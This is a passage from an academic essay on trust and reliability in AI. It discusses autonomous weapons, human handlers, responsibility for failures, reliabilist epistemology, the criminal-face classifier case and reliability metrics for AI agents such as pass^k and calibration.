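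In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) apply the distinction to autonomous weapons. Trust based on predictability is enough for ordinary equipment, but they argue that it fails for weapons that make their own plans in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need something more like the trust they have in one another, which rests on understanding a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, explain that soldiers depend on this understanding to judge how a comrade will act in situations their training could not cover. An autonomous weapon may act in new ways even in a familiar setting, and its reasons may not resemble human ones.

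This may show that a machine needs more than reliability, or only that it must be reliable in more conditions. Suppose the tests of a warehouse cart's brake cover 90% of the situations in which people step in front of the cart, and the brake works 99.9% of the time in those. The other 10% are new, such as a worker riding a scooter or carrying a mirror. Over 10,000 occasions, the brake should fail about nine times in the familiar situations. It might fail anywhere from zero to 1,000 times in the new ones, so the total could be anywhere from about nine to 1,009.

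An engineer then discovers that the cart stops whenever its program can't identify what the camera sees. Learning about this disposition gives her reason to expect a total closer to nine. She now has a better estimate of the brake's reliability in untested conditions, which she got by studying how the brake works instead of counting its successes. In this case, the workers need only reliability over more conditions, but a track record alone could not have established it.

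Unpredictable actions don't necessarily make a machine unreliable, either. Danks mentions that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won with the help of a move that no human player would have made. Someone who can't foresee any of a program's moves may still be nearly certain that it will beat her. She only needs to predict whether it will succeed, and she can often do that without knowing how.

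Reliability is harder to judge in war than in a warehouse because an enemy can choose the conditions. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks points out that a few pieces of tape can make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An opponent who found a similar weakness in a weapon would exploit it as often as possible, so a success rate averaged over past conditions would then mean little. Commanders would need a separate rate for each condition, including conditions that the enemy might invent. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood raises a related objection, that some critics of autonomous weapons treat reliability as a simple measure.

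The case for requiring more than reliability is stronger when nobody has decided what would count as success. Suppose a drone is ordered to destroy a truck and finds it parked beside an ambulance that the orders do not mention. The commander needs to know what the drone will prioritize, and cannot learn this from its record of destroying trucks. We could define reliability as doing what the commander would have wanted, but that standard already includes the judgement that soldiers look for in a comrade. Roff and Danks are therefore right that success at a fixed task is not enough, although a commander could learn a machine's priorities without assuming that it has beliefs or values as people do.

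### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who operate opaque AI systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers, much like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler cannot fully predict a dog or explain what happens in its brain, but has learned from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Roff and Danks's slides had already suggested specialised handlers as one route to trust, and Wood works out what the job would involve.

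An AI system's handler would start work while developers were still training it. She would learn what data they used, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field she would decide whether conditions were safe enough to let it act, and she would be responsible for the result. Afterwards she would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than being able to see how the system reaches its decisions.

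He also acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. One fault can affect many networked weapons at once, and an enemy can poison the data a system learns from. Handlers may also grow too fond of machines meant to be expendable. Wood cites news reports of a soldier who wept when he brought in a damaged bomb-disposal robot he called Scooby-Doo, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one.

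The proposal depends heavily on handlers' intuitions, but Wood offers no experiments showing that people develop accurate ones about AI. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, while software may give no sign that it is about to fail. The experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues showed that working closely with a system does not guarantee an accurate view of it. A software update can also make some of the handler's experience out of date overnight. Wood himself says that handlers need some technical knowledge as well as familiarity. His advice that handlers should try to break the system seems more useful, because doing so produces a record of failures that other people can check.

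British military rules rely less on intuition. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for UK defence teams, connects Roff and Danks's concerns with November 2024 guidance that requires qualified staff, understandable designs and continuous assessment. These requirements could all help an operator judge how a system will behave in a new situation without having to bond with it.

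### Who is answerable

Part of this dispute is only about words. Even if everyone agreed on how often a brake fails in each condition, what it is for, and who must pay if a cart hits someone, Ryan would still refuse to call the brake trustworthy, and Simion and Kelp might still insist that it is. The warehouse's managers, however, would have nothing left to decide. Everyday speech favours Simion and Kelp, since people often say they trust their cars, though Durán and Pozzi regard this as a figure of speech.

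The choice of word might still affect what people do. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy will help companies shift blame onto it. Kelp and Simion worry that patients will refuse good diagnostic systems they do not trust. Neither side tests these predictions. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Fei Song (2023) proposes a compromise in which the technology has to be reliable and the people and institutions around it have to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network of well-meaning people and reliable tools can still treat some groups unjustly.

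Agreeing on terms would not settle who is answerable for a failure. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for everything it does. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to keep their products from harming people, even when those products can act in unexpected ways. Bryson would hold the manufacturer or the owner liable. She warns that giving AI systems legal personhood would create "the ultimate shell company", which people could use to avoid their own obligations. She argues that the threat of losing money or liberty deters people, but that nobody knows how to build a machine that it would deter in the same way.

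Wood holds the handler responsible, while Fang argues that responsibility should follow the real division of abilities and must not fall entirely on the last person to use the system. Suppose a manufacturer tests a brake only on dry floors and does not say so. The warehouse runs the carts on a wet floor, and one of them hits a visitor while a handler is on duty. By Fang's principle, the manufacturer should answer for hiding the limit, the warehouse for how it used the carts, and the handler only for what she could have known and prevented.

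Wood's version is fairer than it may seem, because his handlers help train the system and can refuse to use it. But a hospital that buys a finished diagnostic program usually can't have its doctors help train it. Calling those doctors "handlers" would blame them even though they lack the knowledge that is supposed to justify the blame.

### Doing a bad job reliably

A machine can also do exactly what it is for and still cause harm. J. Adam Carter, another critic of Simion and Kelp, gives the example of YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. The system might do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories, and it would then seem to be perfectly trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

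Kelp and Simion accept that a system whose function is to keep people watching would be trustworthy at that task. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly kills when his boss orders it. On their view, moral rules may give us reason to change the system or stop using it, but do not affect how trustworthy it is. Fang disagrees, arguing that reliability concerns whether a system performs its function consistently, while trustworthiness also depends on whether the function is worth performing. He concludes that "reliable AI" cannot replace "trustworthy AI".

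Kelp and Simion's answer is clear enough if the speaker names the task. But a viewer who hears only that the system is "trustworthy" will probably assume that its recommendations are good for her. YouTube could be right to rely on the system to hold her attention even if she is wrong to rely on it to find videos worth her time.

Wood describes one weapon that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but never checks for civilians, and another that hits fewer vehicles because it holds back when civilians are near. He argues that ranking the two on a single scale of trustworthiness makes no sense, since one may be more reliable at striking and the other more ethical. Some of this conflict disappears if the army defines the weapons' function as hitting only lawful targets, because the weapon that holds back is then the more reliable one. But the army has to choose that definition before it counts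 any failures, and a high success rate is not evidence that it chose well.

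## When a reliable process justifies believing its output

Many AI systems produce statements that people then believe or doubt, rather than acting on the world as a brake does. Suppose the warehouse mounts a camera above a blind corner and connects it to a screen, which shows "lane clear" whenever a trained network finds no cart in the image. A worker reads the screen and believes that no cart is coming. He can't see round the corner, and he doesn't know how the network works. Philosophers who study knowledge would ask whether his belief is justified, meaning roughly that he formed it properly and would not be right merely by luck. One influential answer is that this depends on how often the process that produced the belief gets things right.

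### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a theory of justification has to consider what caused a belief. During the Watergate scandal, for example, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that he could not doubt Nixon's honesty, but this inability would not have justified his belief. Nor is someone justified in believing a true mathematical theorem only because of muddled reasoning. Goldman observes that processes we regard as bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view is called process reliabilism.

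Justification comes in degrees on this view. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because close looks produce fewer mistakes. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability, but he does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. If the corner screen is right 999 times in 1,000, a worker who believes it the one time it is wrong is still justified.

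Reasoning and memory need a weaker standard, because even excellent reasoning produces false conclusions from false premises. Goldman requires such processes to be conditionally reliable, meaning they mostly give true results when they start from true beliefs. For the conclusion to be justified, the starting beliefs must be justified too. He concedes in a note that a chain of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right only about 60% of the time.

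The most disputed part of the theory is that people need not know that their beliefs are justified. Goldman's example is someone who learned a fact from good evidence and later forgot that evidence. She can't defend the belief, but he holds that it is still justified because of its history. Philosophers call this view externalist. An internalist view requires everything that justifies a belief to be accessible to the person who holds it, according to a definition by Laurence BonJour that Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*.

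### Processes that nobody can check

Externalism is attractive for computers because nobody can follow everything they do. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a time when she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Opacity is relative to a person, so a program can be opaque to a warehouse worker but not to its programmer.

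In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek divide the problem into access and checking. A person might never see the steps, because the computer generates and discards them too fast. Even if she could see them all, she might not have time to check them. A program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who understands the processor's circuits, because she can justify every step. But suppose the corner network performs a billion multiplications for each image. A person who checked one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to check one image. She would then know that the computer had multiplied correctly, but she might still not know why those particular numbers work well for finding carts.

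Durán and Formanek argue that a person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computer simulation, even if nobody has surveyed every step. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's principle. If justification required surveying every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results of most modern computation.

They add a demand that Goldman does not make. A researcher who claims that her simulation is reliable must give reasons, and Durán and Formanek list four sources for them:

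- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree, since a result that appears in only one may come from that model's simplifications.
- The record of successes and failures of the methods used.
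- Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers gives untrustworthy results if its number generator is faulty, so someone has to test the generator and then justify the test. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

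Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as error rates and data handling. The second is how well developers have built scientific concepts and theories into the algorithm. The third is social and covers the debates, experiments and replications through which a community accepts or rejects the results. Durán compares these indicators to the reasons for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics, the user's training and a scientific community able to judge the user's reports.

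His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It used a search method with a good record, and its data connected diseases, genes and drugs according to accepted biology. After the announcement, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, particularly in patients with poor immunity. The researchers behind the proposal accepted limits on when to rely on the system. Nobody had to trace every step of the computation for this, but people did need to know what data and biological theories the developers had used. His theory therefore depends on some knowledge of a system's design.

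### The network that sorted faces

In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of ranking, the area under a curve. This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the network would have about a 95% chance of rating the one from the criminal group as more criminal. Durán reads the score as about 95% of photographs classified correctly, which is strictly a different measure.

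Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. The original result therefore reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs, not just memorisation. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán calls the network unreliable, which is surprising because he defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. Some of his reasons do concern reliability. Developers can raise a score by choosing convenient data and adjusting settings, and he doubts that the network would score as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

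Another reason is that criminals may be a small share of the people the network classifies. Suppose the network really does classify 95% of each group correctly, and a police force uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have committed crimes. It would label 95 of those 100 as criminals, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 people labelled as criminals, or about one in six, would have committed crimes. A process of believing the label "criminal" would therefore produce mostly false beliefs, even though 95% of all the network's outputs were correct. The problem was much smaller in Wu and Zhang's collection, where about 40% of the people belonged to the criminal group.

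The meaning of the label also matters. Durán points out that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which the network does not represent. If police and courts were harsher on people with certain faces, a network could predict convictions well but crimes badly, and a user could mistake its measured accuracy for accuracy about crimes.

Durán's remaining reason is harder to express in terms of reliability. He says that the network is disconnected from established knowledge about crime, and that facial traits alone could not justify calling someone a criminal, however accurate the network was. But if it kept identifying people who had committed crimes, in every country and for decades, with hardly any false accusations, it would be reliable by his definition. He would then need another standard to reject it, such as agreement with accepted science. He also accepts that later testing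 can justify believing the results of pure data analysis, as clinical trials do for a proposed drug, but he does not explain why no amount of testing could do the same for the face classifier.

The theory is more consistent if we treat the indicators as evidence of reliability. Durán understands reliability as a propensity, meaning what an algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, not only what it has done so far. Scientific grounding gives people a reason to expect success in untried cases. We should then conclude that nobody had shown Wu and Zhang's network to be reliable, and that using it on the public would probably produce many false accusations. People may also have moral reasons for refusing to judge strangers by their faces, but those reasons would apply even if the network made no mistakes.

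### Reliable processes that nobody has reason to trust

BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), BonJour's intuition is that Norman's belief is unjustified, although process reliabilism seems to imply that it is justified. Keith Lehrer's similar example is closer to AI. Without telling Mr Truetemp, a surgeon implants a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. Many people hesitate to say that he knows the temperature.

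Suppose a stranger installs the corner screen overnight without leaving any test results, and it is right 9,999 times in 10,000. The first worker to believe it in the morning is using a reliable process but, like Truetemp, has no evidence that it is reliable.

Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles those on the bad list. This explains why we judge Norman harshly, but not whether we are right to do so. Jack Lyons limits the simplest kind of justification to beliefs from systems like eyesight, which develop through learning and inborn constraints. That limit may exclude Norman if he acquired his power suddenly. It helps less with the screen, because the worker's eyes work normally when he reads it, and the doubtful step is his inference from the words to the lane.

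Another reply relies on what the person should have considered. In Goldman's 1979 paper, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents convince­ingly lie to him that he had amnesia and that the memories are not real. Jones ignores them. Goldman says that Jones's beliefs about that time are unjustified, because he would have given them up if he had used the evidence he had. Goldman later suggested that something similar might be true of Norman. A worker who knows that untested equipment often fails has a comparable reason to doubt a strange new screen. But someone who knows nothing about equipment has no such reason, so his belief would still be justified under this reply.

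Computational reliabilism deals with the problem by separating two claims. The worker's belief about the lane may be justified because the process is reliable, but if he also claims that the screen is reliable, he needs reasons. This explains why a manager is wrong to tell workers to cross whenever the strange screen shows "lane clear", since she is vouching for the process without any reason to think it reliable. It does not settle whether Truetemp knows the temperature.

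The reasons must also come from somewhere other than the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable. If each step uses a reliable process, reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though her method could never have revealed a fault. Other theories have this difficulty too, and some philosophers would rule out any investigation that could not count against the hypothesis. A worker who reads "lane clear" 200 times without looking round the corner has likewise collected no evidence that the screen is reliable.

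### Which process has to be reliable

Even a careful test leaves open which success rate applies to a particular output. Suppose that over a year somebody checks 10,000 of the corner screen's outputs by looking round the corner. One rainy night, the screen correctly shows "lane clear" and a worker believes it. The same output belongs to several classes:

| Class of output | Images checked | Correct | Success rate |
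|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Night images | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
| Night images in rain | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| This image only | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If justification requires a process that is right at least 90% of the time, the worker's belief is unjustified when we class the output as a night image in rain and justified when we use any of the other classes, even though every rate in the table is correct. Goldman noticed this problem in 1979, including the case in the last row, where a class with a single member must be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

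Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turn this problem into a general objection. In their example, Smith looks through a window and sees a maple tree. The process that led to her belief counts as seeing, as identifying a tree by its leaves, and as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window is solid. These types of process have very different success rates. Conee and Feldman argue that a reliabilist needs a general rule for choosing the relevant type, because anyone who chooses case by case can pick whichever type gives the verdict they already favour. The rule must also give plausible verdicts without relying on another theory of justification. A rule that sorted beliefs by whether they were based on adequate evidence, for instance, would be reliabilist in name only. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

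James Beebe proposes dividing a class only as long as the divisions make a statistical difference. Darkness and rain affect the screen's success, so we should count rainy nights separately, but the day of the week probably doesn't, so we can ignore it. Critics reply that the divisions may never stop at a useful point, because some combination of glare, puddles and angles might separate the 70 correct outputs from the 30 errors, again leaving classes that are always right or always wrong. Lyons instead proposes describing the exact procedure that produced a belief, together with the conditions that affect the procedure in a lawlike way, such as lighting.

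Other philosophers look to ordinary language. In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. Such descriptions may work for human beliefs, but most people would probably say the worker knew the lane was clear because he read it on the screen. That answer leaves out the rain, which makes the difference in reliability.

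Bishop argues that the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because each sometimes lets people defend a belief by saying that they used a reliable method, and they must then say which method. If so, the problem is no special reason to abandon reliabilism, but people still need to know which rate to use.

The worker should use the narrowest class that he can recognise and that has enough data. He can see that it is dark and raining, so he should use 70% and look round the corner himself. A colleague who reads the same output in a log the next day, with no record of the time or weather, has only the 99% figure. The 70% figure comes from only 100 images, so the true rate for rainy nights could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%, and a class of five images would be far too small to give a useful estimate.

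Conee and Feldman could fairly object that this rule depends on each person's evidence, so it does not save a theory in which justification depends on reliability alone. It is a rule for using reliability figures, and people can apply it only if they know something about where the figures came from.

### The person who reads the output

The worker and his colleague start from the same output. Philosophers disagree about how much of the route from the camera to their beliefs counts as the process. Goldman, with some hesitation, included only events inside the believer's nervous system, which would leave out the camera and the network. Durán and Formanek instead applied the word "reliable" to the computer simulation.

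Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the process must include both the machine and the person. They discuss KIARA, a German project to develop robots that help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer might steer such a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory while its software labels objects on her screen. If a label reads "door, 100%", a novice may consider it beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door. Someone who knows the system's limits will treat the number more cautiously. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another.

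Suppose the robot displays "door, 100%" for 100 objects, of which 90 are doors and ten are cupboards or painted panels. The novice believes every label, so 90% of her beliefs are true. The expert distrusts 15 labels because of poor light or a strange angle, and withholds judgement on those objects until she has checked them with another camera. Nine of those 15 labels are wrong. She believes the other 85, of which 84 are correct, so almost 99% of her beliefs are true. If the task requires at least 95% of beliefs to be true, the expert's process is reliable enough and the novice's isn't, although both use the same robot.

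Schmidt and Blatt say their case is easy to imagine, but they don't test it in an experiment, so whether real experts do better is an open question for each system. The limits of the robot's radiation map show what the training would have to cover. The map works for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may also contain radioactive material that is not solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta radiation. An officer who doesn't know this could believe that a room is safe because the map doesn't show the danger.

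Misunderstanding what an output means can do similar damage. Durán describes a network that predicted risk for patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low risk. The prediction fitted the hospital data, but doctors assumed that it compared patients who received the same care, when care had differed with the patient's background. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean that an asthmatic patient needed less treatment would have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

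A success rate from testing the machine alone is therefore only part of what a user needs to know. That rate is still worth measuring separately, as Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge, because a reader's skill can't make up for machine errors she has no way of noticing.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Schmidt and Blatt also claim that the required success rate rises with the stakes. They use a well-known pair of stories in which a man goes to pay in a cheque on a Friday, finds a long queue, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and goes home. If a delay would cost him a small fine, we may say he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, many people would say he doesn't know until he has checked, although his memory is equally good in both stories. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment. By the same reasoning, a 95% success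 rate might justify believing a robot's labels in a training exercise but not in a real bomb laboratory. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes also call for more thorough reasons.

Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment. They say that the man knows equally well in both stories, but that it would be reckless to act on his knowledge in the second. This dispute makes little difference to the police officer, because the threshold for acting depends on the stakes either way. Suppose that relying on a label does *B* units of good if the label is right and *C* units of harm if it is wrong. If the label is right with probability *p*, relying on it does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a correct label saves one minute and a wrong one wastes nine, the threshold is 90%. If a wrong label does 999 times as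 much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 99.9%.

Paul Humphreys made a related objection to judging algorithms by their success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates it with a face-recognition program that identifies suspects correctly for years and then names an innocent person. The error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks one this serious can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

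Durán replies that it matters whether the error was random or systematic. He suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, people may attribute it to chance and keep their opinion of the program. This test is weak for many trained networks because they always give the same answer for the same photograph, so a repeated error may affect thousands of people or only one. Testing new photographs of similar people would be more informative.

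In another of Durán's examples, NarxCare, a system that rates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. This was one mistake among a great many ratings, but anyone who learns its cause can predict similar mistakes about other pet owners. Doctors would then have reason to distrust the system's warnings about those patients, even if its overall success rate had barely changed.

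### Reasons for relying on a process

Inkeri Koskinen raises a different worry in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023). She notes that scientists constantly use colleagues' results that they lack the expertise to check, and that they can do so responsibly because those colleagues are answerable for their work. Scientists also accept complicated instruments if someone understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Nobody fully understands an opaque AI system, and the system can't take responsibility, so she calls reliance on it blind.

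"Blind" seems too strong a word for trust in a system that people have tested thoroughly. A scientist who knows how often a network has been right, on which kinds of data, and who checked has reasons to rely on it, even if she can't follow its calculations. Koskinen is right, however, that these reasons come from people. People chose the test images, decided what counted as an error and reported the results, and they can answer for their work. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users can't assess a system themselves and so will have to depend on independent certifiers.

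A process can therefore be reliable without anyone knowing it, as the stranger's screen was, and workers who believed the screen would nearly always be right. Reliabilists and their critics still disagree about whether those beliefs were justified from the start. But anyone who relies on the screen responsibly, or tells others to, needs some reason to think it is reliable for people like them in conditions like theirs. They don't need a full account of the network's calculations, although evidence from inside a model can sometimes supplement its track record.

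Such reasons also help people notice when a process stops being reliable. Suppose a second warehouse has an identical screen, and its manager has tested it in daylight, at night and in rain. At first both warehouses are equally safe. Then the company fits brighter lamps that shine into both cameras. The second manager knows that her tests covered only the old lamps, so she can switch the screen off until she has repeated them. The first manager has no tests to compare with the new conditions, and may learn that the lamps affect the screen only when it fails to show a cart coming round the corner.

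## Measuring how reliably an AI system behaves

The manager who tested her corner screen in daylight, at night and in rain has to turn the right and wrong outputs into a claim that other people can use. Engineers usually start with the reliability function, *R*(*t*), the probability that a system works for a period *t* without failing. If *T* is the time of the first failure, then *R*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*). The function starts at 1, before the system has had a chance to fail, and never rises as *t* increases.

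For a brake, it is easier to count uses than hours. If each use fails with probability *q*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The good warehouse brake fails once in 10,000 uses, and people step in front of a cart 40 times a day. The brake therefore has a 99.6% chance of getting through a day without a failure, 92% for a month of 21 working days, and 37% for a year. The bad brake, which fails once in 20 uses, has a 13% chance of getting through one day.

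For a machine that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. If the rate is constant, the probability of running for a time or distance *t* without failure is *R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*). Real rates often change, because parts wear out and software updates make a system better or worse. Pan and colleagues looked for such changes in California's records of cars dropping out of self-driving mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, which looked like a slight improvement under the usual calculation of uncertainty, which assumes that dropouts happen independently. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance expected if dropouts were independent, and after a correction for this the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction, while Zoox's rate stayed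 flat.

The period can be measured in units other than time. Pan and colleagues describe research that counts the conversation turns until a chatbot under pressure first contradicts itself, much as an engineer would count the hours until a bearing breaks. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk that a contradiction would follow.

### Failure definition, envelope and evidence

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. All three take more work for an AI agent than for a brake. The definition of failure has to cover wrong results and also unacceptable ways of working, such as unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Suppose the warehouse uses an agent to process returned goods. If the agent refunds the right amount but opens another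 customer's file in the process, it has failed by this definition, although a test based only on the refund would count it as a success.

An agent's operating envelope includes its intended users, the kinds of request they make, the software tools it depends on and any hostile conditions it should withstand, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Evidence of the agent's reliability comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

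Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply all of this for agents built on language models, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, users can ask for almost anything, and the surrounding software keeps changing. They instead offer measurements of behaviour that people can make now, without claiming to redefine reliability, and note that software engineers also began by counting defects and developed their formal theory later. As a result, most of the proposed scores are not probabilities of working without failure, so a robustness score of 0.9 doesn't mean that an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task.

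### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report an average from a single attempt at each task. Suppose the warehouse tests two agents on ten kinds of return. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success with every kind. The steady agent always succeeds with nine kinds and always fails with the tenth, returns of items bought partly with a gift card. Both agents average 90% accuracy. But if the manager picks one kind at random and submits it five times, the erratic agent has a 59% chance of getting all five right (0.9⁵), while the steady agent has a 90% chance.

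Researchers describe repeated attempts at a task with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p* and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. Averaging either measure over a benchmark's tasks gives a score for the whole benchmark.

| | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
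|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The erratic agent scores higher on pass@5 and lower on pass^5, so which agent ranks higher depends on the measure. A programmer who can ask for five versions of a program and test them all automatically needs only one success, so pass@5 is more useful. The warehouse should use pass^5 if every attempt sends money to a customer, because every attempt then has to be correct.

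The last column uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)², which the researchers average over all tasks. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on each task. The steady agent scores 1 on each task, including the one it always fails. An agent that approved three out of five identical refund requests would score only 0.04 on that task.

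Outcome consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that always fails every task also scores 1. Estimates from a few attempts are too high on average. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss should score 0, but with five attempts per task it would average 0.2, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.

Consistent behavior also has a drawback, because every customer who used a gift card gets the wrong refund until somebody notices the problem. But once the manager knows, she can have staff handle those returns, much as the warehouse could park its carts when the floor was wet.

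### Four dimensions of an agent's behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues compared how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1, where higher scores are better.

Consistency covers how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Two metrics compare the actions it takes on repeated runs of the same task. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other counts how many actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's. An agent that acts differently each time is harder to audit. Another metric measures how much the agent's use of resources such as time and money varies between runs. It divides the standard deviation for each resource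 by the mean, averages these ratios, and converts the average *v* into a score of e^(−*v*). If resource use typically varies by as much as its mean, the score is 0.37.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when something changes. The researchers change the wording of a task or the format of the data, or make tools fail occasionally. The score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks as first worded and 72 after rewording scores 0.9. Because the score compares totals, it may not reflect instability in individual tasks. If rewording caused ten new failures and ten new successes, the score would be 1 even though 20 results had changed. One of the indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a benchmark that checks whether a model's individual decisions stay the same when the testers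 move or reword the options, and whether they hold when the testers negate the question.

Predictability, for Rabanser and colleagues, concerns whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. This is narrower than a person's ability to foresee failures, since the manager could learn about the gift cards without asking the agent anything. They use three metrics:

- Calibration error. Sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence. In each group *b*, take the gap between the average confidence *c̄* and the success rate *ȳ*, then average the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks in each group, which gives Σ (*n*_b/*N*)|*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|.
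- Discrimination, or AUROC. Pick one successful task and one failed task at random. The AUROC is the probability that the agent attached higher confidence to the successful one. Tied pairs usually count as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.
- Brier score. For each task, take the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², so lower is better.

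The researchers subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher numbers are better for all three measures. The table shows both without this subtraction for two imaginary agents that each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The uniform agent assigns 70% confidence to every task, while the discerning agent assigns 95% to each task it completes and 30% to each task it fails.

| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
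|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Discerning agent | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |

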